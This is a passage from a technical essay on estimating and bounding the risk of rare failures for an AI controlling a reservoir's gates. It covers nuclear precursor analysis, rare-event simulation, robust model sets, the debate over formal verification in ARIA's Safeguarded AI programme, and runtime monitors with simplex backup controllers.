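2. For each remaining event, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened, with the broken parts marked as broken.
3. If the event was a disturbance such as a power cut, the model gives the probability that core damage would follow. If a safety system was merely out of order, the model gives the extra risk during the time it was unavailable.
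4. The event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold for some disturbances is higher. It is a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000.

A simple way to turn precursors into an accident frequency is to add up their probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on, and divide by the number of reactor-years T:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i$$

Suppose reactors lose outside power once in 20 reactor-years on average, and each loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. A record of 1,000 reactor-years would contain about 50 losses of power. Adding up their chances of core damage gives 0.05 expected accidents, or 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. The same record has a 95% chance of containing no core damage from this cause, so counting accidents would usually give an estimate of zero.

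The largest score on the NRC's list is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which therefore counts as four-tenths of an accident in this kind of sum. Most precursors count for far less. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over the decade from 2015. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so without them the estimated risk for the decade would have been about a third as large. Precursors provide more data than accidents do, but a few rare events still dominate the estimate.

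The estimate is right on average only if the model's probabilities are right and every route to an accident passes through exactly one counted precursor. A generator fault followed months later by a power cut might be counted twice, so analysts search for failures that overlap in time. The estimate omits accidents that have no precursor.

The model's probabilities also don't account for anything the model omits. Most of the regulator's plant models leave out internal fires, internal floods, or both, although the highest-scoring precursor was a fire. Analysts have to assess these hazards using other studies and their own judgement. The models did not all include earthquakes until 2017, or high winds until 2020. But analysts compare each event with the model and change the model if the event doesn't fit, so a near miss can reveal a missing branch before an accident does.

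The reservoir's lake gives no such warning. A real ridge of debris might leak or slump before it failed, but someone would have to be watching it and recognise a muddy trickle as a near miss for a dam further down the valley.

### Tests in harsh conditions

Engineers can create the conditions that produce near misses instead of waiting for them. Suppose a driverless car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. That is one collision per 100 million miles. To show on public roads that the rate is no higher, engineers would need about 300 million miles without such a collision. On a test track, they could stage the encounter 3,000 times. If the car stopped every time, the rule of three would bound its failure rate at 1 in 1,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, this supports the same claim about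 collisions.

Testing on a track avoids all that driving because the encounters are common enough to count on ordinary roads. But the engineers have to assume that a staged encounter is as difficult as a real one, and a dummy on a dry track in daylight may be easier to avoid than a child at dusk. The result also covers only the one kind of encounter they staged.

Harsh tests can also expose faults that ordinary running hides. In 1977 technicians at the Duane Arnold reactor bench-tested six steam relief valves, which are seldom needed while a plant runs normally. Four did not open, and the other two opened only above the required pressure. In 1973 operators at Browns Ferry were preparing to test how the plant would cope without outside power when vibration made them stop the turbine, and the plant actually lost that power. Two emergency cooling systems then would not start until the diesel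 generators were running, because the logic that reset them needed alternating current. Testing either system with the power on would not have revealed this fault.

The reservoir engineers could test the AI in a simulation with an inflow of 50 million cubic metres, without having any particular cause in mind. The dam would overflow, and they might then ask where so much water could come from. That would be valuable, but the specification limits a probability, and the test shows only what happens if the inflow occurs. The engineers would need another way to estimate how likely such an inflow is.

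### Rare-event simulation

If the engineers trust their model, they can calculate the probability of a rare event by simulating it. Plain simulation is slow. The fitted inflow model produces a day above 20 million cubic metres about once in 500,000 simulated days, so estimating that probability to within about 10% takes some 48 million days. Importance sampling gets the same precision with far fewer:

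1. Choose a second distribution g that makes large floods common. Here the engineers can raise the median inflow from 2 million to 20 million and leave the spread unchanged.
2. Draw N inflows from g. About half of them exceed 20 million.
3. Give each inflow x the weight f(x)/g(x), where f is the density under the fitted model. The weight corrects for having drawn large floods too often.
4. Add up the weights of the inflows above 20 million and divide by N.

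$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{x_i>20\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

About 520 draws are now enough for 10% precision. With a million draws, the engineers would know the fitted model's probability, 2.06 in a million per day, to within about 0.2%. But the true probability, including the lake, is 102 in a million per day, nearly 50 times higher. Extra draws do not correct this error because they make the estimate converge on the model's probability.

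For a process that develops over time, such as a storm, it is hard to choose g in advance. Splitting instead starts many runs of the simulation, pauses them at intervals, copies those heading towards the rare event and ends some of the others. It also adjusts the runs' weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. If it copies a run once, for example, each of the two versions carries half the original weight. The weighted share of runs that reach the event is the estimate of its probability.

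Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used splitting to study week-long summer heatwaves over France and the American Midwest. They ran 400 simulations with PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model. To decide which simulations to copy, they trained a fast neural network on 100 years of PlaSim's output and used it to forecast how hot the target week would be in each one.

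Checked against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, the 400 guided runs gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 unguided runs were accurate only for heatwaves no rarer than about once in 50 years. The neural network's forecasts were good enough to pick out promising runs, but it was a poor substitute for the physical model. When it generated 50,000 summers on its own, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that recur at least every few decades.

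Choosing the wrong guide can give misleading results. The usual version of the method copies the runs that are currently hottest. In this experiment it produced hardly any heatwaves above the once-in-100-years level, which made it look as if heat had an upper limit. The researchers could tell the limit was false because they had 50,000 ordinary runs for comparison, but that many runs of a more detailed climate model would take too much computing. Lancelin and colleagues also say that their work does not address how faithfully PlaSim's rare events represent real ones.

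Some methods find an extreme event without estimating its probability. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona neared Canada in 2022. They adjusted that starting state slightly in each of 1,000 rounds until a weather model turned the storm west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The storm's central pressure was 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. When they changed the starting state at random by a similar amount, none of 1,000 forecasts came close to it. The model's grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

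Hakim and Agrawal stress that their storms are plausible but that they have not estimated how probable they are. They suggest that the probability might be estimated from the chance that a hurricane meets an unusually cold trough of air like the one in their solution. This would be another decomposition, and it would also require knowing whether the two events are independent.

Rare-event simulation therefore solves the problem of calculating what a model implies about its tail, but the engineers still have to assume that the model is correct in the tail. The simulation can expose an error indirectly if it generates something that an expert knows to be impossible, such as more rain than the air could hold. Extreme floods simulated from the reservoir's fitted model would look like larger versions of ordinary floods, and nothing in them would suggest that the model omits a lake.

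## Guarantees over sets of models

Simulating a model for longer gives a more precise account of what that model implies, which is little help if the model is wrong. Engineers who doubt their model can instead give the verifier a set of models and ask for a proof that covers every one. If 𝓜 is the set, the verifier has to show that

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \Pr_M(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \text{limit}$$

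If the true process is in the set, the guarantee holds in the real world. Nobody has to decide which model is right, or weight them as an average would require. But a larger set produces a weaker guarantee or a more cautious AI, and the proof gives no assurance if the true process is outside the set.

### Models that leave things open

A nondeterministic model lists what may happen without giving probabilities. Suppose a person in the reservoir's control room can raise the gates, lower them or leave them alone. A probabilistic model might include a 1 in 1,000 chance that this person lowers them by mistake when the water is high. A nondeterministic model allows all three actions at any time, so the AI passes only if the dam is safe whatever the person does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount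 to a general AI.

Imprecise probability replaces a single probability with a range, or a single distribution with a set of them. Suppose hydrologists will say only that the chance of a large storm tomorrow is between 1% and 3%. This range does not imply that 2% is the most likely value. If a gate sticks once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the weather, the chance of a storm with a stuck gate is between 1 and 3 in 100,000, and a safety proof would use the higher figure. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty that cannot be given a single probability.

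A model is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For example, a model of a cooling tank might specify only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is true, an engineer can use the model to prove that the water never boils, but not that it never freezes, even if it never does. A model that allowed any temperature up to 10,000 degrees would also be sound, but it would be vacuous, meaning too loose to prove anything useful.

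Over-approximations often become looser over longer periods. For example, suppose a smaller reservoir's gates can release 8 million cubic metres a day, and the model allows any daily inflow up to 12 million. The verifier must allow for 12 million on every day of a month, so the AI needs 120 million cubic metres of empty space. If the hydrologists can also establish that no 30-day period brings more than 100 million, the worst case is eight days at 12 million, and 32 million of space is enough. This extra limit makes the model useful, but the guarantee depends on the limit being correct.

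### Contamination sets

The simplest set allows the fitted model P to be wrong a small share of the time, in any way at all. An e-contamination set contains every mixture of the kind used to find the limit on tests, in which an observation comes from P with probability 1 − e and from another distribution R with probability e. Here R can be any distribution, and the worst R always violates the specification. If the violation probability under P is p, the worst-case risk is therefore

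$$(1-e)\,p+e$$

This bound is never below e, however good the proof about P is. It is almost the same as adding the model's error to the proven risk, except that the verifier does the addition inside the proof.

With e at 1 in 10,000 a day, the reservoir's worst-case risk is 3.7% a year, which matches the true risk. To stay within the 0.1% limit, the engineers would need e to be at most about 1 in 1.5 million a day.

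An unrestricted R also adds the same e to the risk of every plan for the gates, so the set gives the AI no reason to keep more empty space in the reservoir. If the engineers limit R to inflows of at most 60 million cubic metres, the AI can prepare for them, and the proof might succeed for any value of e. But the engineers would need to know that inflows won't exceed that limit, and the reservoir would hold much less water for the summer.

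### Robust Markov models

Unlike a contamination set, which treats every step alike, an interval Markov model gives each transition between states its own range of probabilities. Robust Markov models allow the probabilities out of each state to be anything in a given set, and interval models are the simplest kind.

Suppose a reservoir is low, high or overflowing, and that it starts the year low.

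| Daily transition | Fitted probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 2% | 1% to 3% |
| High to low | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| High to overflow | 0.05% | 0.01% to 0.1% |

The verifier works backwards from the end of the year. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of an overflow within k days, starting from state s, and let 𝒫(s) be the set of allowed transition probabilities out of s. Then

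$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P(s)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_k(s')$$

where V is always 1 for an overflowing reservoir and V₀ is 0 for the other two states. If the AI can choose among actions, it takes the one with the smallest worst case.

The fitted probabilities give a yearly risk of 0.7%, and the worst values in the intervals give 2.5%. The calculation lets the probabilities change from day to day within their intervals, which can overstate the worst-case risk if they are really fixed. Here the worst values are the same every day, so fixed probabilities would give the same 2.5%.

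The table has no transition from low directly to overflow, which an outburst flood would cause, and widening the three intervals does not add one. If the engineers think to include the transition but have only their flood-free record to estimate it from, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0008 a day on its probability, and the worst-case risk rises above 25% a year.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a related method called safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them. Such methods need a lot of data, and Delgrange writes that they do not scale to general spaces, though they work well in small problems with a fixed set of data.

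Delgrange also gives an example of an uncertain region that a single model would hide. A delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. A verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified, which it can do only if it tracks how little data the model has there.

### Balls around a fitted distribution

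Another way to build a set is to include every distribution within some distance of the fitted one. This set is called an ambiguity ball, and the distributions it contains depend on the distance measure.

One common measure is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that determines the weights in model averaging. It is the average of ln(q/p) over outcomes drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and the fitted model P. If Q gives some probability to outcomes that P rules out, the relative entropy is infinite, so a ball of any finite radius around P excludes Q. The model fitted to the Pacific Northwest's temperatures before 2021 ruled out anything much above 35.5 °C, so no such ball around it includes a distribution that allows the 39.7 °C reached that June. Swapping P and Q in the formula gives a ball that allows new outcomes. With a radius of 0.01, their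 total probability could be up to about 1%.

A transport distance treats probability as something to be moved. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn P into Q:

$$W(P,Q)=\min\ \mathbb E\,|X-Y|,\qquad X\sim P,\ Y\sim Q$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing X with Y. Moving a little probability to an outcome that P rules out gives a distribution at a finite transport distance from P, so a transport ball around P can include that distribution.

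Each kind of set in the table is centred on the reservoir's fitted inflow model. The table shows how large each set must be to include a model that gives a 50-million inflow a daily chance of 1 in 10,000.

| Set | Size needed to include the lake | Worst yearly risk in a set of that size | Largest size that meets the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7% | 1 in 1.5 million |
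| Relative entropy | 0.0013 nats | 11% | 0.0000001 nats |
| Transport | 4,800 m³ | 19% | 0.2 m³ |

Both balls contain distributions that are much worse for the specification than the lake. In the transport ball, pushing days of 10 to 20 million cubic metres just over the threshold takes less transport than creating floods of 50 million. An engineer who makes the ball big enough to include the lake has to guard against these other distributions too.

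The last column shows how little uncertainty the specification allows. Even when the assumed shape is right, fitting two parameters to 3,650 days of data leaves an average relative entropy of about 0.0003 nats between the fitted distribution and the true one. A ball of that radius already contains a distribution with a yearly risk of 3.4%.

Neither ball can include debris like that in the Sikkim flood, because every distribution in them is over volumes of water.

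### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can also consider a set of prior distributions. Littlewood and Strigini showed that claims far beyond the data need strong prior beliefs, but people seldom have grounds for a complete prior distribution. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. Engineers specify only the beliefs they can defend, then use the worst prior consistent with them.

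Suppose that, after a quick look at a map, the reservoir engineers can defend one belief, that there is a probability c that the valley has no source of outburst floods. They say nothing about how often floods would occur if there were one. After n days without a flood, the worst-case probability of a flood in the next year is

$$\max_{q}\ \frac{(1-c)\,(1-q)^{n}\,\big[1-(1-q)^{365}\big]}{c+(1-c)\,(1-q)^{n}}$$

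Here q is the daily chance of a flood if a source exists. With c at 90% and a ten-year record, the worst q is about 1 in 3,700, or roughly one flood in ten years. A source that flooded more often would probably have shown up in the record, and a rarer one would add less risk.

| Confidence that there is no source | No record | Ten flood-free years | 100 flood-free years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.6% | 0.28% |
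| 90% | 10% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.035% | 0.004% |

With 90% confidence, ten flood-free years reduce the worst-case risk from 10% to 0.37%, which is still nearly four times the limit. Averaging with the same 10% weight on the lake gave a lower risk, about 0.25%, because it assumed that the engineers knew how often the lake burst.

To bring the risk from outburst floods alone below 0.1%, the engineers would have to be more than 97% confident at the start. That confidence has to come from a survey or other valleys. The method also assumes that the daily chance of a flood doesn't change.

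The answer also depends on the question. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the daily chance of a flood is at most 1 in a million, and want to know how sure they can be that it is within the specification's limit of about 2.7 in a million. The worst prior places the other 10% just above that limit, where a flood-free decade is almost as likely as it is at 1 in a million. Ten years without a flood then raise their confidence from 90% to 90.06%.

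### The dispute over useful bounds

Ammann argues that a model can be sound without being exact. She proposes building such models by combining ordinary probabilities with nondeterminism and imprecise probability, so that they can leave open what nobody knows.

Her main example is biological. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she argues, researchers could check every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. They would not have to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is too hard to do at present.

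Another example supports her argument less well. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, the approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's success is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that people can prove them sound.

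Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes the opposite view. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular software-testing library, and likes formal verification as one method among several. He objects that world models move the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

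Hatfield-Dodds also used a biological example, a proposal to require proof that the output of DNA-synthesis machines is safe for humans. He thought this would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. A co-author of the proposal replied that they had meant a simpler rule, under which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That rule is a sound over-approximation if the list is right, because it treats every other sequence as dangerous. The board would still have to make the difficult scientific judgement about which sequences are safe.

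In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed Ammann's claim that sound models can avoid being vacuous. He wanted to see a working demonstration, and he objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is necessary. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

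The sceptics' strongest argument concerns psychology. Suppose a verifier must prove that a chatbot's message will not lead its reader to hurt anyone. A sound nondeterministic model of the reader must allow for anything the reader might do, including violence after a harmless message, so every message fails. With a narrower model some messages could pass, but nobody knows how to prove that a real person stays within it. A nondeterministic model works for the person in the control room because engineers can lock the gates so that no button causes an overflow.

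Ammann concedes much of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots or other problems that depend on what particular individuals do. But she recommends it for containing AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. Her proposal would work for outputs whose safety does not depend on how people react, such as a schedule for a power grid. The sceptics doubt that such outputs cover enough of the work people want from AI.

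Her case is strongest for systems that people have designed, or whose behaviour has known physical limits. A programming language has written rules, and only a limited amount of water can pass through a gate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson's essay setting out his objections, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. But a sound bound may not need complete rules. Engineers could calculate an upper limit on the volume of water in a lake from its area and depth, without understanding how its natural dam would fail.

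But they would have to know about the lake. Engineers who had never heard of it might work out the most rain that could fall on the valley, add a generous margin, and prove the dam safe for every inflow up to that total. Their bound would still be wrong because it left out the lake. Hatfield-Dodds's point about moving the problem also applies to physical systems whenever a sound bound depends on a complete list of causes.

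### Safeguarded AI in 2026

In ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, theory teams are meant to find ways to represent different sources of uncertainty so that others can, in ARIA's words, "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The intended product is a single dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Several of the theory projects have closed and others are still active.

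The programme has changed course since it began in 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and put the money into the proof tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion.

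By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. In a thesis published that month, Ammann still aims for a framework that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and describes imprecise probabilistic models as a later goal of the programme, after deterministic and ordinary probabilistic ones. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof of consistency would not provide the guarantee Ammann wants from a sound model.

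Ammann's programme is putting its new money into software. In September 2026 it invited proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. The two sides disagree least about software, since Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified programs. Success there would show that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it would be weak evidence about physical or social systems. The cancelled second round would have tested more directly whether anyone can build a model of a power grid or a supply chain that is both sound and tight enough to use.

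## Monitoring the model in operation

Engineers can keep testing their chosen model or set of models after the AI takes over the gates. A runtime monitor compares each new observation with the model's prediction and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the two differ too much. Unlike the checks made before deployment, the monitor uses data from the conditions the AI creates, and it can reveal changes that began after the record ended.

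### A monitor for the inflow

Suppose the engineers worry that a wetter climate will raise the median daily inflow from 2 million to 2.5 million cubic metres. The yearly chance of a day above 20 million would then rise from 0.08% to about 0.6%. They can watch for this with a sequential test, which weighs the evidence again after every observation:

1. Each day, calculate the probability density of the measured inflow x under the fitted model, p₀, and under a rival model with the higher median, p₁.
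2. Divide the rival's density by the fitted model's.
3. Multiply the result into a running product, which starts at 1.
4. If the product reaches a chosen threshold, raise the alarm and switch to the backup controller.

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

An inflow of 3 million multiplies the product by 1.30, an inflow of 1.5 million by 0.70, and an inflow of 5 million by 2.05. After those three days the product is about 1.9.

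If the fitted model is right, each ratio averages exactly 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who keeps making fair bets. Someone who starts with £1 and bets fairly has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. The general result, Ville's inequality, is

$$\Pr\big(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } n \mid \text{model right}\big) \le \alpha$$

With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.1%, even if the monitor runs for a century.

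The delay depends on how strongly each day's inflow favours the rival. If the median really has risen to 2.5 million, the logarithm of the product grows by D = 0.1 nats a day on average, so

$$\text{expected delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{threshold})}{D} = \frac{6.9}{0.1} \approx 70 \text{ days}$$

The chance of an inflow above 20 million in those 70 days, before the alarm sounds, is about 0.1%, which is as much as the specification allows for a whole year.

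The alarm can miss smaller changes. If the median rose only to 2.2 million, the product would shrink on average, and the alarm would have about a one in three chance of ever sounding, even though the yearly risk would be 0.18%, nearly twice the limit. An outburst flood would multiply this product by only 16, because the rival model, with its slightly higher median, also gives a 50-million day a very low probability. The engineers can run several products, each against a different rival model, and raise the alarm when their average reaches the threshold, which keeps the same guarantee.

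The method does not need a complete rival model. An e-value is any non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the model is right, and the engineers can multiply e-values from successive days in the same way. For instance, they could multiply the running product by 3 on each day above 8 million and by 0.9944 on every other day. Evidence about rare days accumulates slowly after deployment too, so if such days became three times as common, this monitor would take more than five years to raise the alarm at a threshold of 1,000.

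A product that has run for years also reacts slowly. After one ordinary year it has typically shrunk by a factor of e³⁶, and a change in the river would first have to reverse that shrinkage. One fix is to add 1 to the product each day before multiplying, as if the gambler staked a fresh £1 every morning. The guarantee is then that the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many days as the threshold. With a threshold of 3,650, that wait is at least ten years, and the monitor would detect the rise to 2.5 million within about eight weeks on average.

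All these guarantees limit false alarms when the model is right. A true alarm shows that the model is wrong in some respect, possibly one unrelated to floods. Real storms last several days, for example, so a sensitive monitor might reject the engineers' assumption of independent days while the dam was safe.

### Keeping within reach of a backup

The alarm is useful only if the backup can still rescue the system. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the simplex architecture. This design switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008).

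The condition for switching has to look ahead. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in an allowed state, but no controller can save it. If b is its strongest braking and d its distance from the wall, it is recoverable only at speeds v for which

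$$v^2 \le 2bd$$

A simplex monitor lets the advanced controller do anything that keeps the system in recoverable states. The backup controller takes over when the system nears the edge of that set.

At the reservoir, the backup could be a rule that opens both gates fully. Suppose that this releases 0.5 million cubic metres an hour, and that the largest storm possible under the model brings 20 million in a day, spread evenly, with much smaller inflows afterwards. If the AI's command would keep the gates shut for the next hour, the backup would have the remaining 23 hours of the storm to release 11.5 million. The monitor should therefore allow the command only if the reservoir has at least 8.5 million cubic metres of empty space.

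This shortens the period over which the model has to predict the water level. The engineers need a correct account of only the next hour and the recovery that might follow it, so they need not verify the AI's plan for the summer or forecast the reservoir's level in September. Each check starts from a fresh measurement, so forecasting errors do not build up over the year. The engineers also need not repeat the verification when somebody retrains the AI. But every hourly check relies on the same limit of 20 million, which the lake can exceed at any time.

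This kind of system has already saved a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The advanced controller in this case was a human, and the hazard, hitting the ground, was well known. The aircraft could also measure how close it was.

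Traditional simplex designs need a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is hard for complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which computers control physical equipment. At each step, the backup controller takes the command that the advanced controller proposes and adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the system to safety. A checking module then simulates the whole sequence:

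- If the sequence is safe and ends in a state that the system can maintain forever, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
- If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence in store, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so neither controller can cause an accident, whatever it outputs. A module that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that a good advanced controller keeps control if the other parts work ideally. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks controlled them without the checking module. With the module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern like a roundabout.

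The theorem allows for disturbances, but the checking module has to calculate their effects from an accurate model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model, and that predicted recoveries become less reliable the longer they take. Simplex removes the need to trust the AI, but the engineers still have to trust a smaller, shorter-range model.

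### Warning time

Monitoring can help only if a departure from the model becomes visible before it causes harm. At the reservoir, the inflow data show no sign of the lake upstream until its natural dam bursts, and an alarm then comes too late.

An upstream gauge might add three hours of warning, which is enough to evacuate people below the dam but not to save the dam. The AI can handle 20 million cubic metres in a day, so a flood of 50 million needs another 30 million of empty space in the reservoir. With 12 million a day going out through the gates and an ordinary 2 million coming in, the backup frees 10 million a day and would need three days. In three hours it frees 1.25 million. A sensor on the ridge might detect a leak several days ahead, if somebody knew to put one there.

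The backup must also work in the new conditions. Debris could jam the gates in a flood like the one in Sikkim, or opening them fully could flood a village that has grown up beside the river. A backup that engineers verified against the old model can fail for the same reason as the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a self-driving car several backups for different situations, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on a highway. The car then needs another detector to recognise which situation it is in.

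Backups can cause problems if they intervene too often. Nuclear plants deal with this by using three systems. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer.

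### Recognising the unfamiliar

Some monitors look for inputs unlike anything in the training data, without a particular rival model in mind. There is a simple limit on what they can do. Let A be the set of inputs that a detector flags, with ordinary inputs falling in A with probability at most α. If novel inputs have distribution R and ordinary ones have distribution P, then

$$R(A) \le \alpha + d(P,R)$$

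where d(P,R) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Novel inputs that resemble ordinary ones are therefore hard to detect one at a time, however much data the engineers have.

If novel inputs can have any distribution, there is always one that puts all its probability outside A, the set of inputs the detector flags, and the detector will miss every input drawn from it. This is true even if the engineers know the ordinary distribution perfectly. Detection becomes possible when something restricts the novel inputs, for instance if they must lie far from the old ones in a quantity the detector measures.

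Suppose a landslide blocks the river above the reservoir and cuts the inflow to 1 million cubic metres. This should alarm the engineers, because the landslide has formed a natural dam. But one ordinary day in twelve brings less than 1 million, so a detector using inflow alone could not flag this inflow without also flagging many dry days. A rain gauge would help the engineers notice the shortfall. If it recorded 50 mm of rain, their rainfall simulator would predict an inflow of 6.5 million, far more than the 1 million that arrived.

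Cameras record far more than a river gauge does, but the detector usually works on features that a neural network has extracted from the image. If the network has discarded the detail that makes a scene unusual, the detector cannot recover it. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of images would raise 36 an hour on a camera taking ten pictures a second. Engineers could have the detector combine evidence from many images before raising an alarm, but the car would travel further in the meantime.

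Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association, which found automatic emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as another kind of object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path.

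The repeated changes were a sign that something was wrong, and a monitor might have used them to slow the car. Bloomfield and Rushby favour perception systems that apply this principle by predicting what the sensors will report next and treating a large error as a surprise. If a car ahead suddenly vanished, such a system might change lanes in case a white truck, undetected against the clouds, was blocking the view.

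The Uber case also shows why a monitor needs its own information. A monitor that checks the AI's actions against the AI's picture of the road cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. An aircraft that must stay inside a fixed area is easier to monitor, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position without machine learning. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles, proposes a different design, and tests it on lidar obstacle detection and lane following in simulation and on a physical racecar.

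Delgrange proposes monitoring the safety proof. As an agent collects data and revises its world model, a verifier would recalculate the margin by which the agent meets its specification. If the margin became too small, the verifier could reject risky changes to the agent's behaviour or direct the agent to gather more data. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and the recalculated margin would cover only hazards included in the revised model.

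### Does a monitor concede the point?

The critic who said monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee supports monitoring. He thinks that planning to monitor a model amounts to admitting that nobody has such a guarantee.

He is right about a guarantee that claims to hold in the world unconditionally. For a proof relative to a model, engineers can calculate how much a monitor adds. Suppose the proof allows a daily risk of p, and the model goes wrong with probability e a day. Let v be the chance that the monitor detects the error in time, and b the chance that the backup then copes. The daily risk is at most

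$$p + e\,(1 - vb)$$

For an error as frequent as the lake's, with p at zero and v and b both at 90%, this gives a yearly risk of at most 0.7%, compared with 3.6% without a monitor. To reach the 0.1% limit, vb would have to be above 97%.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can verify a complex AI directly, and they treat the layers in much this way. They recommend a single assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with separate parts for the main system, the runtime checks and the backup, and an explicit argument for how these fit together. They also suggest monitoring the lesser claims in that argument. If a self-driving car often passes within a metre of pedestrians, its sensors may be dirty or its safety case may be mistaken, even if it has not hit anybody.

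On this account the proof, the monitor and the backup each need evidence. The engineers can estimate b for known emergencies by rehearsing them, and they can test v by feeding false readings into the monitor. Estimating v for errors nobody has thought of is much harder. With only a gauge at the reservoir, v is zero for the lake, and the formula gives the same 3.6% that the engineers had without a monitor.
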